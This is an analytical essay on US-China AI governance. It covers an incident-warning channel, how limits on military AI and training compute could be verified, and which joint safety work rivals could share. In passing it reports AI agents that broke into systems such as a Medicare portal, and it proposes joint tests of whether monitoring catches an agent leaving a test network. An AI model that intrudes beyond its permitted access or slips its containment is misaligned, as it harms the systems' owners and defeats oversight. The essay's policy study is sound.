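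Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which set up regular US-China talks on safety at sea. The AI dialogue would establish shared definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for notification, and jointly review each incident. Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups, and existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren's main argument is that such contacts last when meetings are regular and the agenda is narrow.

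The maritime talks are an imperfect example, because China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They had also existed for three years when the Hainan collision happened, and still nobody answered the telephone. Joint review and routine exchange are still good ideas, because people who have met are more likely to recognise a genuine message. But the urgent line should not depend on the meetings, so that technicians could keep sending daily test messages even if ministers cancelled everything else.

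The trade officials who negotiated the channel are poorly placed to respond to warnings sent through it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai defends their role because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. It also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade issues, including export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead recommends a regular exchange between government technical experts in which neither side trades concessions, with export controls kept separate. The Brookings approach is better for an incident channel, because a warning about a failing hospital shouldn't have to wait until a tariff dispute is settled.

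Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, based in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or a similarly critical system, should quickly reach both leaders. The two ideas are compatible if the technical staff receive every message and have standing orders to wake a senior official for the most serious incidents.

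### Objections to the channel

A warning might show a rival what an American model can do and which company lost control of it. If the agent got in through a software flaw that American spies also use, intelligence officials would want to delay the warning. Trump, asked in September about sharing AI with China, said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up" (CBS News). A first warning needn't include the model's weights or describe its method, though. The victim can usually find the time, the address and the damage in its own records, but without the method, it can disconnect one server and still not know how to protect the others. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An agreement would have to say who may see a warning and what they may do with it.

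A state could also lie over the channel, for example by reporting an attack it had ordered as an accident. It can already lie through its embassy, but the channel would add a record of earlier messages, and a government caught sending one false warning would find it harder to get a true one believed. This would deter some lying in peacetime, but very little on the eve of a war. Forged messages are easier to deal with. The 1963 line used encryption from the start, and each country delivered its own keys through its embassy, so a convincing fake voice would not have helped an impostor.

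China might stop answering just when tension is highest. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the current calm, and some failure of this kind seems likely eventually. A warning can help even if nobody acknowledges it, because technicians who read it can still disconnect the affected machines, but a question is useless without an answer. The two governments could at least promise in writing not to suspend the urgent line as a protest, and daily tests would quickly show if either did. The United States would have to accept this too, since it also suspends talks to show displeasure, as it did with Russia in 2014.

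An incident channel is meant to keep one government from mistaking an accident for deliberate escalation, as Tsinghua CISS fears, and retaliating. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering the Medicare portal, and critics who want stronger rules can fairly say that it addresses the consequences of careless testing rather than the testing itself. If the agent is still running, a prompt warning can also reduce the harm from the intrusion.

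Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure. If he is right about the limits, the two governments would do better to get a small channel working than to wait for a larger agreement. They could start with a test message and then rehearse a fictional hospital failure, since Chinese experts have themselves proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. A rehearsal would show which of the six steps fails first without either side having to disclose a real incident.

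## Which limits could be verified, and would rivals accept them?

An incident channel needs little inspection, because a government that receives a warning can compare it with its own records. A limit on military AI is much harder to check. If China promised that an officer would approve every major strike, American inspectors would have to watch Chinese command posts at work, and what they learned would help American forces attack those posts in a war. China would therefore have reason to refuse inspections even if it meant to keep its promise.

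### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model in which one state can secretly build a weapon and another can monitor it, arm in response or attack. Arming and fighting are expensive, so both could gain from a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second gives it better terms in their other disputes. But inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the second state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.

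Some made-up numbers show how these requirements can conflict. A secret weapons programme costs a state 2 a year and has a 20% chance of succeeding in that year. Compared with having no deal, success is worth 60 and keeping the deal is worth 20. The deal ends if the programme succeeds, because everybody then finds out, or if inspectors detect it. If they would detect an unsuccessful year's work with probability *d*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

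(0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 20 ≥ 0.2 × 60 − 2

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose and the right side is what it expects to gain, so *d* must be at least 37.5%. For a second weapon, with success worth 100, *d* would have to be at least 87.5%. If inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of violations would also show the inspectors' government how to win a war with few losses, a deal is possible for the first weapon but not for the second.

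In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave away no militarily useful information, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would leave neither state militarily worse off than it would be without a deal. So distrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office in charge of hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and that inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

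### Why AI is harder to inspect than a missile

According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), two features of a technology help predict how badly inspection will conflict with secrecy. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The second is how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer, and if the technology is widespread, getting closer will expose many unrelated secrets.

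Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. Ships have many military and commercial uses, but a spy can recognise a battleship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, but nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites are both widely used and hard to tell from civilian equipment. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

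Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987, fell between these extremes. They were easy to distinguish from civilian machines, but they were small and mobile enough to hide from satellites, and factories made them alongside other weapons. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would see American stealth and radar technology. It later proposed a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The treaty also set a date for inspections to end.

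After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals without changing the balance of power. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. A later government in Washington or Beijing might therefore accept a limit on AI that the current one refuses, even if the technology stays the same.

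AI has no physical features like the size and shape that identified a banned missile. The same model can plan a supply convoy or an air strike, and the two uses may differ only by a page of instructions. Inspectors would need to see inside systems that armies and companies also use for many other purposes. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems.

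They are probably right about the finished software, but they treat AI as a single technology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. In this respect, it is more like making nuclear fuel than writing a computer virus. Inspectors could check some limits on training without learning how an army uses the finished model.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, which helped cause talks on a missile freeze to fail in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could similarly run military AI only in declared buildings with no civilian customers. Civilian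 data centres would then hold fewer military secrets, but the declarations would show an enemy which buildings to bomb.

### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what inspectors would have to establish about large uses of AI, meaning those that keep thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that no chips in known data centres are doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A government determined to cheat will look for the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 95% of cheating in known data centres but have only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, it will build a hidden one.

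| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How many chips an owner has and where they are | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing | Sales records exist, and video checks are fairly established |
| Data-centre inspections | The buildings, chips and cables | Anything that happens between visits | Usable now |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The purpose of the work, and small jobs | Meters exist, but researchers can't yet match their readings reliably to AI work |
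| Records of data moving between chips or out of the building | Whether the traffic fits the work the owner declared | Undeclared data centres | Mostly research proposals |
| Secure chips that log their own work | Which model, code and data they used | Flaws that the maker or a spy has hidden in the chip | Ordinary security features exist, but not a version that rivals could trust |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | What employees know | A small, loyal team | Usable now, with unknown effectiveness |
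| National intelligence | Hidden sites and private plans | Whatever spies fail to find | In use, but hard to show to others |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine several of these methods to offset the weaknesses of each. They expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until research improves them. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.

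Work from 2026 is similarly cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the strictest audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, aren't yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence about declared computing, but it isn't designed to find undeclared computing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether other states could detect a data centre hidden on the sea floor, because nobody had seriously investigated this.

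Enforcing export controls offers a chance to practise verification. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), tools that help the United States enforce its chip rules could later support international agreements. For example, auditors might check how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, though this method is still new. But China is unlikely to trust a tool that the United States developed to keep chips away from it. Chinese engineers would at least have to examine the tool, and preferably help design it.

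Inspectors also have to decide what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate is breaking the rules. This gives states a reason to admit inspectors, but the presumption proved badly wrong in Iraq. An agreement on AI would be safer if a state that refused one kind of inspection could offer another, such as sealed meters outside a laboratory instead of a visit to it.

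### Why counting chips says nothing about a commander

Suppose inspectors can account for 98% of the work done by a data centre with 100,000 chips. The other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, enough for a sizeable secret project. Software that recommends targets might run on only eight chips, or 0.008% of the total, which inspectors would have no chance of noticing. A hacking agent is just as hard to detect because it also needs very little computing power to run.

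Even perfect records of chip use would not show whether humans were in control, because they would look much the same whether an officer studied each AI recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in a second. The army's own approval records would be more useful, but they wouldn't show whether officers had thought about the recommendations before approving them. The share of planted mistakes that officers rejected would be better evidence, but it would be just as useful to an enemy trying to work out how easily it could deceive them.

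As a narrower step, an army could give the other side a short code each day, calculated from its approval records. The code would no longer match if anyone changed the records. After a disputed strike, the army could release the record of that strike alone and prove that nobody had written it afterwards. This wouldn't prove that the officer had thought about the decision, but it would make a cover-up harder while keeping the other records secret.

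### One promise for each risk

| Promise | Evidence of compliance | Secrets the evidence exposes | Temptation to cheat | Value without verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never authorises a nuclear launch | Published procedures and officers' accounts of exercises, though neither is proof | How launch orders travel, which would help an attacker to block them | Low, unless leaders fear that a first strike would kill them | Moderate: few leaders want to break it |
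| A person approves every major strike | Records of who approved it, when, and what they saw | Intelligence sources and targeting methods | High in wartime | Low in wartime, though it can shape training |
| No disruption of civilian infrastructure | No attacks, and no hidden access when utilities search their networks | How the victim detects intruders, if it has to prove a breach | Moderate in peacetime, high when war seems near | Moderate: victims notice a blackout but may not know who caused it |
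| Safeguards against the spread of hacking ability | Tests of published models, and audits of how companies protect closed ones | Weak points in companies' security, and the hacking methods that testers use | High, because safeguards cost money and customers | Moderate for published models, which outsiders can test; low for closed ones |
| Prompt notice of incidents involving AI agents | Warnings that match the victim's own records | What failed, and part of what the model can do | Moderate, because of embarrassment and lawsuits | High: even occasional warnings help, and a missing one costs the other state little |

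The promises on infrastructure and incidents need the least inspection, because breaking them leaves traces on the other side's own computers. They fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice for technologies in the dead zone, which is to limit what states do rather than what they possess. The drawback, they say, is that a state can respond only after the damage is done. That is tolerable if a hospital has to use paper records for a day, but much less so if the damage is a nuclear launch.

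Verifying the nuclear promise may not be worthwhile, because convincing inspections would expose the systems that a state most needs to protect, and neither government has much reason to cheat. The promise about strikes is more of a problem, because the temptation to cheat is high and the useful evidence is secret. The two governments could start with the narrower pledge about uncrewed systems firing on each other's crewed ships and aircraft, because the victim would at least know that an attack had happened and could demand the record.

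### What rivals could work on together

Governments could make verification easier by developing the methods jointly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. It could do so because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for similar opportunities in AI. They asked whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They found shared written procedures and research on verification safer than shared infrastructure and tests of models. Methods for measuring how much computing a company used, for instance, probably don't make its models better.

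Verification research still has risks. An inspector who confirms the number of chips in a data centre may also see its security system, and a partner who helps design a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Written procedures are safer because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details to report without seeing each other's models, although each might try to write the rules in its own favour.

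Officials have so far focused on testing. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which could help an attacker, because testers need techniques that get a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it is. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and is now part of how some models work. A difficult hacking test would also give a developer a score to train towards. If the British AI Security Institute gave Chinese testers the full design of its hardest network, a Chinese developer could use it to train a model to hack better, and an American developer could do the same with a Chinese test.

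Governments could instead share when they test, which dangers they test for, how many attempts they allow and what result would delay a release, while keeping the tasks and the most effective instructions secret. But then neither side would know how hard the other's tests were, and passing an easy test proves very little. Exchanging old tests that the newest models already pass could reduce this problem. Each side can also test the other's open-weight models without permission, as the British institute did with two Chinese models in July.

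Tests of containment may be the best place to start. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI doesn't seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the models' own abilities. American and Chinese engineers could each check whether their monitoring would notice an agent leaving a test network, then compare how long they took to stop it. Such tests are directly relevant to the break-ins of summer 2026, and neither side would have to show the other how to attack anything.

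### Do states accept only the limits they never meant to cross?

NIPP (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control, argues that hostile states won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If rivals give up only what they don't want, arms control achieves nothing when it matters. NIPP also accuses Washington of ignoring violations to protect the negotiations, and of keeping to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

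The record on AI so far fits the first charge quite well. States often agree most readily to promises that change the least. Biden and Xi's nuclear statement and China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons both required very little of the governments behind them.

Older agreements did restrict weapons that states valued. The great naval powers limited battleships, the pride of their fleets, in 1922, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that states accept limits they can check safely, even on important weapons. But the naval powers kept spending on other arms, and Germany and Japan later abandoned the limits. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. A limit on large training runs might similarly hold for some years while governments put more money into smaller or better-hidden systems.

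An easy promise can still affect what officials do. After Biden and Xi's statement, an engineer who wanted to remove the human decision from a nuclear command system would have to argue against a president's public commitment. Officers could build the rule into exercises, and foreign analysts would notice if a government stopped repeating it. These effects are plausible, but no public evidence shows that the statement has changed any system. Published changes to purchasing requirements, training manuals or exercises would be better evidence than another joint statement. Without them, the promise probably hasn't affected what officials do.

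NIPP's charge about ignored violations is harder to answer, because a government that has praised an agreement does have a reason to overlook its failure. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing on some responses in advance. For instance, they could agree that if one side left the incident channel's test messages unanswered for a week, the other would automatically stop sharing its monthly reports. The sharing would then stop unless officials decided to excuse the violation.

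### Developers and states outside the deal

A promise between the United States and China doesn't bind a developer in France or a hacker in Iran. Which states matter most depends on the promise. Russia has more nuclear warheads than China, so a nuclear pledge that excludes Russia leaves out a large part of the danger. Iran and North Korea matter at least as much as Russia for a pledge not to attack infrastructure.

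Open-weight models are hard to control once anyone can download them, because small-scale use falls outside the checks that Baker and colleagues describe. The best time to check such a model is before its developer publishes it, when the checks can still focus on a large training run in a known data centre. A joint rule could require developers to test models for hacking ability before release and withhold the weights of any that do too well. The rule would cover both makers of the strongest open-weight models that the British institute tested, since they are Chinese companies. It would also restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, at least while the leading American developers keep their best models closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, most likely access to chips.

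A company could also move its training to a third country. The November chip rule already applies to Chinese companies abroad, but inspectors would need the host government's consent to enter a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. Reliable chip inventories also depend on other countries. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so their records would be among the best evidence of how many chips exist. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan's government as a party.

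Outside states can weaken a deal between two countries. The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty didn't bind China, which built a large force of the same kinds of missile, and the first Trump administration gave this as one of its reasons for leaving. If France or the Gulf states came close to the frontier of AI while the United States and China held back under an agreement, both would face the same pressure to leave it. An agreement could allow for this by letting other states join on the same terms and letting the two governments revise a limit when an outsider passes it.

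Neutral inspectors could, in principle, tell each side whether the other was complying and reveal nothing else. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both governments trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep spies out of their teams. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that spies would be kept out, because US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying in the 1990s.
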